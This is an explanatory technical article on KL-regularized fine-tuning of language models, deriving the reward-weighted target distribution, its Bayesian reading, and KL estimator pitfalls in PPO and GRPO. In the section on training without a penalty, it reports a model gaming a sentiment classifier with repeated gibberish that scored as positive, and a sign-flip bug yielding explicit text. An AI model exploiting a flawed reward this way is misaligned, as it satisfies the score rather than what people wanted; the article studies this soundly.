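# KL-regularized fine-tuning of language models and the reweighting of offline trajectories

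## Language models as policies and the reference model

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model to earn a high score, or reward, while keeping its behaviour close to that of a fixed reference model. The training objective combines the average reward with a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses this objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) attributes the success of ChatGPT's release to RLHF.

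The usual way to optimize the KL-regularized objective is to have the model generate responses, score them, update the model, and repeat this many thousands of times. But the objective also has an exact solution, which is the reference model's distribution with extra weight on the responses that score well. This makes it possible to use ordinary supervised training on existing responses instead, weighting each one by its score. In principle, both methods produce the same model.

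### Policies, trajectories and returns

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 of them). For any text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole response y = y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x then follows by multiplication:

p_θ(y|x) = p_θ(y₁|x) · p_θ(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p_θ(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

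Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. For example, a response of 24 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 17 million. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives a probability to each action it could take in a given state. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so a language model is already a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, instead treats the whole response to a prompt as one action, after which the model receives a reward and the episode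 ends.

A trajectory, τ, is everything generated in one attempt at a prompt. For a simple question, it is just the response. In a dialogue, or a task where the model runs programs and reads their output, it is the whole sequence of turns and feedback, of which the policy generates only its own turns. The return, R(τ), is the trajectory's total reward. It may come from a reward model, which is a second network fitted to human judgments of which response is better, or from a program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

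### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two language models p and q and a given prompt,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_τ p(τ|x) · log( p(τ|x) / q(τ|x) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it uses the natural logarithm, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, about 2.72. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

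Suppose a reference model has three possible responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.59 nats, and the divergence of the old from the new is 0.50. The order matters because the divergence is an average of the log probability ratio, weighted by the first distribution. The gap can be much larger. If fine-tuning puts all the probability on C, the divergence of the new model from the old is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, but the divergence of the old from the new is infinite, because the old model still produces A and B and the new one gives them zero probability.

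For two language models p and q, KL(p‖q) measures how much more probable p makes its own responses than q does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) let a model move 10 nats from its starting point on a task with continuations of 24 tokens. A typical continuation from the fine-tuned model was then about 22,000 times as probable as under the original model, or about 1.5 times as probable per token.

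There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the KL divergence by averaging the log-ratio over samples. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) instead computes it exactly, because its multiple-choice setting has only a handful of answer options.

### Supervised, online and offline training

Supervised fine-tuning takes a set of prompts with responses worth imitating and adjusts θ to make those responses as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the data:

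L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(y|x) ], averaged over the pairs (x, y) in the data set

Pretraining minimizes the same kind of loss on a vast quantity of text (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*), and fine-tuning minimizes it on a small, chosen set. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labelers. Minimizing this loss also minimizes KL(p_data‖p_θ), the divergence of the model from the data distribution, because the two differ only by a term that does not depend on θ. This divergence is an average over the data, not over the model's own samples. If the data set holds a single response for each prompt, a model flexible enough to fit it perfectly gives that response probability one.

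Online reinforcement learning trains a policy on responses it generates itself. The model generates a batch of responses, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the better ones more probable before the model generates the next batch. Two algorithms dominate the literature on language models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between sampling a batch and making several passes over it. PPO compares each action's current probability with its probability when the batch was sampled, and removes the incentive to push the ratio of the two outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. For language models, it usually also needs a value model, which is a network that predicts the expected return. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value model by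 sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing each response's reward with the group's average.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define the offline setting as learning from previously collected data, with no further collection during training. The stored trajectories may come from an older version of the model, a different model or people. Reusing them avoids the computation needed to generate new text, but because they stay fixed while the policy changes, they can become less representative of what the policy would generate.

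Ziegler and colleagues use "online" and "offline" in a different sense, to describe how they collected human labels for the reward model. The policy itself trained online in both conditions, on two million freshly sampled responses.

### What happens without a penalty

The plainest goal for training is the highest expected return:

J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ], with τ drawn from p_θ(·|x)

A policy's expected return is the average of the trajectories' returns, weighted by the probability the policy gives each trajectory. It cannot exceed the highest return, and it equals that return only when all the probability is on trajectories that achieve it. For example, if the responses A, B and C have returns of 0, 1 and 1.2, the reference model's expected return is 0.42, and a policy that splits its probability evenly between B and C has an expected return of 1.1. Moving more probability from B to C keeps raising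 the expected return until C has all of it and B has none, even though B's return is nearly as high.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. When several responses tie for the highest return, the optimum may divide the probability among them in any way, but everything else still falls to zero. (A checker that gives 1 to every correct answer creates many such ties. The optimum then need not be a single response, though nothing in the objective keeps the correct answers varied either.)

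Korbak and colleagues argue that neither poor exploration nor a faulty reward causes collapse. A learner that explored every possible sequence, or whose reward function captured human preferences perfectly, would still arrive at the same collapsed optimum. They grant that there is a case for wanting only the single best output in translation or summarization. But a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that draw on all of it often beat the single most probable output. These benefits are reasons to avoid collapse, but they don't affect the mathematical result. That result describes only the optimum, and a training run that stops early may be some way short of it.

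Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without a penalty to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. The samples they printed for three quite different passages were all the same string of nonsense, ending in "flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the classifier gave such output a 99.97% probability of being positive. The policy had collapsed onto one string, as the argument predicts, but the classifier, which was trained on product reviews, also gave very high scores to text that no reader would call positive. Adding a bonus for randomness eased the collapse by making the gibberish more varied, but the classifier still scored it just as highly.

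### The KL penalty

The remedy is to subtract a charge for distance from a reference model, p_ref:

J_β(θ) = E[ R(τ) ] − β · KL(p_θ‖p_ref)

The reference model stays fixed and is usually the model from which training starts. The coefficient β, called the temperature, sets how much each nat of KL divergence from the reference model lowers a policy's score. With β = 0.5 in the three-response example, the collapsed policy scores 1.2 − 0.5 × 2.30 = 0.05, and the reference model scores 0.42. The policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected return of 0.9 and scores 0.61, so moving partway from the reference model now scores higher than either extreme. The highest-scoring policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(R(τ)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

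Because the divergence is itself an average over the policy's own samples, the penalty can go inside the reward. Each trajectory then earns

R(τ) − β · log( p_θ(τ|x) / p_ref(τ|x) )

and a response loses reward to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. A response that the reference model would never produce carries an infinite penalty, which rules it out whatever its return.

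Jaques and colleagues brought this penalty to neural sequence models that composed melodies and generated molecules as strings of characters. Their rewards came from rules of music theory and from measures of how drug-like a molecule is. Because the music rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, the team penalized divergence from a fixed copy of the pretrained network. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller seeks reward while staying near some default behaviour.

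Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to GPT-2 and to rewards fitted to human comparisons. They used it to keep the outputs random enough, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid, and, on the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. They scaled the reward to have a variance of 1 under the starting model and set β to 0.1 for news summaries, so a divergence of 10 nats from that model offset one standard deviation of reward. A bug showed that the penalty has little to do with the quality of an output. It flipped the sign of the reward while the penalty still favored natural language, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

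For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference and applied a KL penalty at each token to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though this result reflects the whole training recipe and not just the penalty.

Current practice varies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a KL penalty to a reference model, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. Without the penalty, the objective is reward alone. The clipping in PPO and GRPO does not replace the penalty, because it limits each update only relative to the policy just before it, and many small updates can still take the policy far from the starting policy.

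Notation varies too. Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of the temperature, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Jaques and colleagues divide the reward by a constant c, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by c.

### A penalty or a hard limit

Some authors constrain the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. They maximize the expected return subject to KL(p_θ‖p_ref) ≤ Δ, with Δ in nats. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) still uses this constraint, with a Δ that grows with the length of the response.

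The penalty and limit versions largely agree. If the best policy under a penalty β lies Δ nats from the reference model, it is also the best policy within Δ nats. Any policy within that limit with a higher expected return would have a penalty no larger than this policy's, and so a higher penalized score, contradicting the assumption that this policy has the best one. Conversely, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem with a limit has a single solution with the same exponential form, its strength set so that the divergence equals Δ exactly.

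This correspondence holds only when the limit binds. In the three-response example, a policy that always produces C has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference model, so a limit of 3 nats allows it and doesn't change the solution. In general, the limit has no effect once Δ reaches −log p, where p is the total probability that the reference model gives to the top-scoring responses. If p is 1%, this happens at 4.6 nats. By contrast, a penalty with any β above zero leaves some probability on every response that the reference model can produce.

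A single β corresponds to a limit on the divergence averaged over prompts, not to the same limit on every prompt. It lets the policy move further from the reference model on prompts where there is more reward to gain. Yang and colleagues instead limit the divergence on each prompt separately.

All of this concerns exact optima. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, and adjusted β during training to reach it. β rose by 2% at the next update if the measured divergence was at least 20% above the target, and fell by 2% if it was at least 20% below.

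## The target distribution that the KL penalty defines

For each prompt, a single distribution over trajectories maximizes the penalized objective J_β, and a short calculation finds it. We assume for now that the policy can be any distribution, not only one that a neural network can represent. We also assume that the environment, such as a program that reports test results, always gives the same reply to the same text, because randomness in the environment complicates the result.

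### Deriving the optimum

The problem is to choose a probability p(τ) for every trajectory so as to maximize

Σ_τ p(τ) · [ R(τ) − β · log( p(τ) / p_ref(τ|x) ) ]

while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing under a constraint. The method adds a term λ · (Σ_τ p(τ) − 1) to the objective, where λ is a number still to be found, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero:

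R(τ) − β · log( p(τ) / p_ref(τ|x) ) − β + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every trajectory, the rest of the expression, the return after the penalty, must also be the same at the optimum. If it were higher for one trajectory than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the average.

Solving the equation for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = p_ref(τ|x) · exp(R(τ)/β) · exp(λ/β − 1)

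The last factor doesn't depend on the trajectory, and the probabilities sum to one only if it equals 1/Z(x). The result is the target distribution:

p*(τ|x) = p_ref(τ|x) · exp(R(τ)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E[ exp(R(τ)/β) ], with τ drawn from p_ref(·|x)

Z(x) is the partition function. If one trajectory's return is higher than another's by β, the target multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e. Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this formula briefly in 2019 but, as Korbak points out, gave no derivation or reference.

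Adding a constant to the return of every trajectory for a prompt leaves the target unchanged, because the numerator and Z(x) are multiplied by the same factor. Ortega (2026) shows in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* that, in a more general setting, an update of this kind determines rewards only up to a constant for each context. The target is therefore the same whether correct and incorrect answers score 1 and 0, as in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), or 0 and −1, as in *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

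A trajectory that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible under the target, because giving it any probability would make the KL penalty infinite. Language models seldom give any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is on how much a trajectory's probability can grow. If all returns lie between 0 and 1, Z(x) is at least 1, and no trajectory's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A correct proof that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts would then appear at most about once in 45,000 attempts under the target.

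### Reward maximization as distribution matching

Setting derivatives to zero only shows where the objective is flat. To prove that p* is the maximum, take any policy p_θ and compute its reverse KL divergence from the target, KL(p_θ‖p*). Substituting the formula for p* gives

KL(p_θ‖p*) = E[ log p_θ(τ|x) − log p_ref(τ|x) − R(τ)/β + log Z(x) ], with τ drawn from p_θ(·|x)

= KL(p_θ‖p_ref) − E[R(τ)]/β + log Z(x)

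= log Z(x) − J_β(θ)/β

and rearranging gives

J_β(θ) = β log Z(x) − β KL(p_θ‖p*)

A KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so no policy can score above β log Z(x), and only p* reaches that score. Cohen and colleagues call this equation "remarkable" and say they had not found it in the literature on KL-regularized reinforcement learning, although Korbak's thesis contains it as a step in a proof.

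The first term on the right does not depend on θ, so maximizing the penalized score is the same as minimizing the policy's distance from p*. The penalty therefore gives training a fixed target that depends only on the reference model, the returns and β. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *DRIFT* to train towards p* on stored trajectories.

The equivalence also holds when no θ reproduces the target exactly. The highest-scoring policy is then the one closest to p* in reverse KL, though another policy could be closer under a different measure of distance.

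The identity is also useful for evaluation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes comparing training methods by average reward minus the KL penalty, because this score measures how close each method comes to the target. For two policies trained with the same β, the difference in score divided by β is the difference in their distances from p*, so Z(x) is not needed. Computing the distance itself does require Z(x), which *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates by sampling several responses from the reference model and averaging exp(R(τ)/β), though a small sample can miss rare responses with high returns.

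### An example with four trajectories

Suppose a prompt has four possible trajectories, with reference probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and returns 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. At β = 0.5 the multipliers exp(R(τ)/β) are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815, 0.665 and 0.074, which add up to Z = 2.154. Dividing each product by Z gives the target. The table shows the target at this and other temperatures.

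| β | τ₁ (return 0) | τ₂ (return 0.5) | τ₃ (return 1) | τ₄ (return 1) | Expected return | KL(p*‖p_ref), nats | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ (reference model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.30 | 1 |

At β = 0.5 the most probable trajectory is τ₂. Two others have twice its return, but the reference model produces τ₂ much more often than it produces them. All four trajectories have the same penalized return, β log Z, which is 0.38. For example, the penalized return is 0 − 0.5 · log(0.28/0.60) for τ₁ and 1 − 0.5 · log(0.034/0.01) for τ₄.

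The reference model has no KL penalty and scores 0.25. That is 0.13 below the maximum, so by the identity it lies 0.27 nats from the target. A policy that always produces τ₃ has a perfect return, but it scores 1 − 0.5 × 2.41 = −0.20, which is worse than the reference model, and it lies farther from the target, at 1.18 nats.

Lowering β to 0.1 raises the multipliers to 148 for τ₂ and about 22,000 for τ₃ and τ₄. The expected return nearly doubles, but the divergence from the reference model becomes seven times as large. τ₃ and τ₄ keep their nine-to-one probability ratio at every β because their returns are equal.

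As β approaches zero, only the trajectories with the highest return keep any probability, and the target becomes the reference model's distribution conditioned on producing one of them. The divergence approaches −log 0.10, or 2.30 nats. With no penalty at all, any division of probability between τ₃ and τ₄ would be optimal, whereas any positive β, however small, fixes the split at nine to one. As β grows without limit, all the multipliers approach 1 and the target returns to the reference model. The best achievable score, β log Z, approaches the maximum return as β approaches zero and the reference model's average return as β grows.

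### Pass/fail rewards

When the return is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, everything depends on one number, the reference model's pass rate on the prompt. Call it ρ, and call the target's pass rate μ. Dymetman derives

Z = 1 − ρ + ρ · exp(1/β)

μ = ρ · exp(1/β) / Z

The second formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the ratio of passes to failures. Dividing μ by 1 − μ gives

μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) · ρ/(1 − ρ)

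so the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), whatever they were before. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4. A prompt that the reference model passes half the time then has a target pass rate of 88%, but one that it passes 1% of the time has a target pass rate of only 7%. At β = 0.1 the 1% prompt rises to 99.6%, while a prompt with one pass in a million attempts rises only to about 2%. Training usually applies a single β to all prompts, so on the hardest ones even a policy that matched the target perfectly would mostly fail.

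The formula also works in reverse. A target pass rate of μ requires

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) − log( ρ/(1 − ρ) )

To reach a 90% pass rate, β should be about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.455 if it passes half the time. If the reference model passes 90% of the time, no reweighting is needed and β is infinite. Korbak had complained that β is a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning", and Dymetman suggests choosing the pass rate and computing β from it. This requires knowing the reference model's pass rate, ρ, which can be estimated from a batch of its samples.

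The divergence from the reference model that goes with a pass rate of μ is

KL(p*‖p_ref) = μ · log(μ/ρ) + (1 − μ) · log( (1 − μ)/(1 − ρ) )

KL(p‖p_ref) rises towards −log ρ as the target's pass rate μ approaches one, where ρ is the reference model's pass rate. With ρ = 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 nats at a 90% pass rate and 2.30 nats in the limit. In that limit, the target is the reference model conditioned on passing, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It has the smallest KL(p‖p_ref) of all distributions p that always pass.

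### What the target implies for each token

The formula for p* gives the probability of a whole trajectory, but a language model writes one token at a time. To find the target's next-token probabilities, let s be the prompt and everything written so far, and let a be a possible next token. When the only reward comes at the end, two functions are enough to define them:

Q*(s,a) = V*(s followed by a), or R(τ) if a completes the trajectory

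V*(s) = β log E[ exp(Q*(s,a)/β) ], with a drawn from p_ref(·|s)

V* is the soft value, and these equations compute it backwards from the ends of the trajectories. Substituting them into each other repeatedly shows that exp(V*(s)/β) is the average of exp(R(τ)/β) over every way the reference model might continue from s. At the prompt, before any token, V* equals β log Z(x). The target's next-token probabilities are

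p*(a|s) = p_ref(a|s) · exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β )

Multiplying these along a trajectory recovers the original formula. Each Q* cancels against the V* at the next step, leaving only the final return and the soft value of the prompt in the factor exp((R(τ) − β log Z(x))/β).

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) derived relations of the same form for an objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of closeness to a reference model. The recursion for V* is a "soft" version of the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. As the temperature falls, the soft version approaches a maximum over actions.

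The soft value of a token can differ greatly from the average return after it. Suppose that τ₁ and τ₄ in the example begin with the token A, and that τ₂ and τ₃ begin with B. The reference model picks A 61% of the time. Its average return after A is only 0.016, because it then almost always produces τ₁, while its average return after B is 0.62. At β = 0.1, however, the soft value of A is 0.59 and that of B is 0.86. The target still begins with A about 10% of the time, and in 99.7% of those cases it continues to τ₄, which the reference model rarely does. Using average returns instead of soft values would cut the probability of A to 0.4% and nearly eliminate τ₄, which has a perfect return.

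The target's probability for a token therefore depends on everything that may follow it. For a pass/fail reward and a very small β, the target multiplies each token's reference probability by the factor by which that token changes the reference model's chance of passing. If a first step in a proof cuts the chance of success from 20% to 10%, the target makes that step half as probable. Computing these factors exactly would require summing over all continuations, which is infeasible for long responses. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a loss that fits the target token by token, and notes that this loss needs a soft value at every point in the response, which a single score at the end doesn't provide.

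### The Bayesian reading

The formula for p* has the form of Bayes' rule. Under that rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence (the posterior) is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). In the formula for p*, the reference model is the prior, exp(R(τ)/β) is the likelihood and Z(x) is the overall probability of the evidence.

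*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial by Levine (2018), covers a general version of this idea called control as inference. The tutorial adds a binary variable to each step of a trajectory, which is 1 if the step is "optimal", and defines the probability of a 1 as the exponential of the reward. Conditioning on a 1 at every step gives a posterior that weights each trajectory by its exponentiated total reward. In this framework, the soft value is the log probability that all remaining steps will be optimal. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, but shows that this loses no generality because the log of any other prior can be added to the reward. With a language model as the prior and rewards divided by β, the posterior is p*.

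For exp(R(τ)/β) to be a probability, no return can be positive. Subtracting the highest return from all of them ensures this without changing the target. In the four-trajectory example, the returns become −1, −0.5, 0 and 0, and at β = 0.5 the probabilities of "success" are 0.14, 0.37, 1 and 1. One could then sample exactly from p* by drawing a trajectory from the reference model, keeping it with its probability of "success", and otherwise discarding it and trying again. About 29% of samples are kept at β = 0.5 and 10% at β = 0.1.

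The target has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, but the update is not always literally Bayesian. Ortega distinguishes literally Bayesian updates, where the signal is a random variable in one fixed probability model, from updates that only have the same form. Korbak and colleagues give an example that can be literal. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the target is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. When the reward is a score from a reward model, nobody observes the success that the likelihood describes, and the score and β determine its probability. For example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the likelihood to the fifth power, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence five times. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly calls exp(R(τ)/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the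 target a generalized Bayesian posterior.

### Inference or reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is better understood as variational inference than as reinforcement learning. Variational inference approximates a posterior with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions, which it finds by maximizing a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Here that log-probability is log Z(x), and the bound is J_β(θ)/β, which equals log Z(x) − KL(p_θ‖p*).

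They see the main benefit as separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it. A poor result can then come either from a target that does not capture what people want or from a policy that fails to match the target. The separation also puts fine-tuning in the same framework as methods that change how a model generates text without changing its parameters, such as discarding unacceptable samples.

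They argue against the reinforcement learning label on the grounds that maximizing reward without a divergence leads to collapse, while minimizing a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. Their evidence for the second claim is generative distributional control, which minimizes the forward KL from a chosen target and gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence, not because it maximizes reward. They add that folding the penalty into the reward makes the reward unusual, since it then depends on the policy's own parameters.

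The comparison supports the claim that matching a distribution can work without a reinforcement learning algorithm. It does not show that the reward matters less than the divergence, because the target has to encode people's preferences, and in p* the reward encodes them. The dependence on the policy's parameters also makes little practical difference. Korbak's thesis shows that the extra term this dependence adds to the gradient averages to zero, so an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm still works. Given the identity for J_β, the two descriptions have the same optimum, and the choice between them mostly affects which methods come to mind.

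*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bayesian description to steer models that outsiders can use only through an interface and so cannot train. The method runs several trajectories in parallel, and at intervals copies the promising ones and drops the rest, so that those remaining approximate samples from p*. A separately trained network identifies the promising ones. In three simulated environments, for online shopping, science experiments and crafting items, the method beat prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat training with GRPO. The network predicts ordinary future reward instead of the soft value, which could badly undervalue a token like A in the example, but the team found that it performed well compared with the exact version, which takes more computation.

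In the AI safety paper *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat fine-tuning with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way to condition a model that predicts text. But they are unsure whether a model trained with RLHF is still best described as a predictor.

Korbak and colleagues note that their Bayesian account does not yet explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model throughout RLHF training. The account also offers little guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters. Because it takes the reward as given, it cannot correct a reward model that does not accurately reflect what people prefer, and the model's mistakes enter the posterior as if they were evidence.

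## From fresh samples to a weighted loss on stored trajectories

Online reinforcement learning moves the policy towards p* by following the gradient of J_β, which requires new samples from the policy at every step. If training instead minimizes the divergence between the policy and p* in the opposite direction, the reference model can generate all the samples before training starts.

### The gradient of the penalized objective

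The parameters θ affect J_β in two ways. They determine which trajectories the policy produces, and they appear in the penalty itself. *Advantage Matching* (2026) therefore derives the gradient of the reward term and the gradient of the KL term separately. Both follow from the rule ∇p_θ = p_θ · ∇log p_θ, and together they give

∇J_β(θ) = E[ ( R(τ) − β log( p_θ(τ|x)/p_ref(τ|x) ) ) · ∇log p_θ(τ|x) ] − β E[ ∇log p_θ(τ|x) ], with τ drawn from p_θ(·|x)

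The second average is the extra term that Korbak's thesis shows to be zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of the policy's probabilities, and that sum is always one. This leaves an ordinary policy gradient with the penalized return in place of the return.

For the same reason, subtracting a constant from the penalized return of every trajectory for a prompt does not change the average gradient. Such a constant is called a baseline, and a good one makes the gradient less noisy. At the target, every trajectory for a prompt has the same penalized return, β log Z(x), so using that value as the baseline makes each sample's gradient contribution zero.

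J_β(θ) equals a constant minus β · KL(p_θ‖p*), so the gradient of the reverse KL is −∇J_β(θ)/β. Gradient ascent on the penalized objective is therefore gradient descent on the reverse KL, up to the factor β in the step size.

The average in this gradient is over p_θ, which changes with every update. Samples from the previous policy then come from the wrong distribution, so to reuse them, we must weight each by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These ratios stay manageable only while the two policies are close, so PPO and GRPO make a few updates on each batch and then sample again. Mu and colleagues point out that in multi-turn tasks, every sample is a whole exchange, so sampling takes more compute as the number of turns grows.

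### Estimating the penalty

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways to estimate the KL divergence from samples. For a trajectory drawn from the policy, let r = p_ref(τ|x)/p_θ(τ|x). The estimators are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL(p_θ‖p_ref). It has the right average, but it is negative for every sample that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that even a batch average can be negative, although the true divergence never is. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, a term that averages zero and tends to cancel k1's fluctuations. k3 has the right average and is never negative. k2 is never negative either, but its average is slightly off.

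Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were much closer, at 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, but the bias of k2 was 25%. For measuring a divergence, k3 looks like the best choice.

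Training uses the gradient of the divergence, however, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to the fact that changing θ changes both the estimator's value on a fixed sample and which samples the policy produces. Each change contributes one part of the gradient. Putting the penalty in the reward treats the estimate as a constant and computes only the second part, while putting it in the loss and differentiating it computes only the first. The table shows the average gradient from each choice, for whole responses sampled from the current policy.

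| Estimator | Penalty in the reward | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient | Zero, so no penalty at all |
| k2 | Biased | Correct gradient |
| k3 | Biased | Gradient of KL(p_ref‖p_θ) instead of KL(p_θ‖p_ref) |

InstructGPT's recipe uses k1 in the reward, and GRPO popularized k3 in the loss. With k3 in the loss, the policy still stays near the reference model, but the optimum is no longer p*. Tang and Munos give the new optimum as β · p_ref(τ|x)/(λ − R(τ)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This probability falls much more slowly than an exponential as the return drops. In the four-trajectory example at β = 0.1, the trajectory with a return of zero has a probability of 6% under the new optimum, compared with 0.03% under p*.

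With k3 in the reward, the average gradient equals the gradient of KL(p_θ‖p_ref) − KL(p_ref‖p_θ). Close to the reference model, the two terms nearly cancel, so there is almost no penalty. Further away, the second term can grow without limit, and training can keep lowering the penalty by making the reference model's responses less and less likely under the policy.

A token cannot affect the log-ratios of the tokens before it, so its gradient needs only the penalty from that token onwards. Several open-source implementations count only the token's own log-ratio, which leaves out its influence on the rest of the response. Tang and Munos show that such a loss gives at best part of the gradient, and that applying k3 token by token in the loss does not produce the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

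### Whether the errors matter in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, at β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable in several runs, probably because its gradient adds noise even though it is zero on average. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

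Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward, which has the correct gradient, did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative gains for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). The team also tried adding the penalty to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient and so makes the gradient correct for k3 too. In a shorter run with Qwen, every configuration with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss.

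These results favour the correct gradient, but they don't fully isolate its effect. Raising β lowered scores in both stable configurations, and the same β may not restrain the policy equally under two different penalties, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because its effective penalty was stronger. Shah and colleagues examined the policies' entropy and their divergence from the starting model but found no explanation there. On a code-reasoning task, training without a penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the samples came from a policy several updates old. In that setting, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each kept training stable, while runs without a penalty were unstable.

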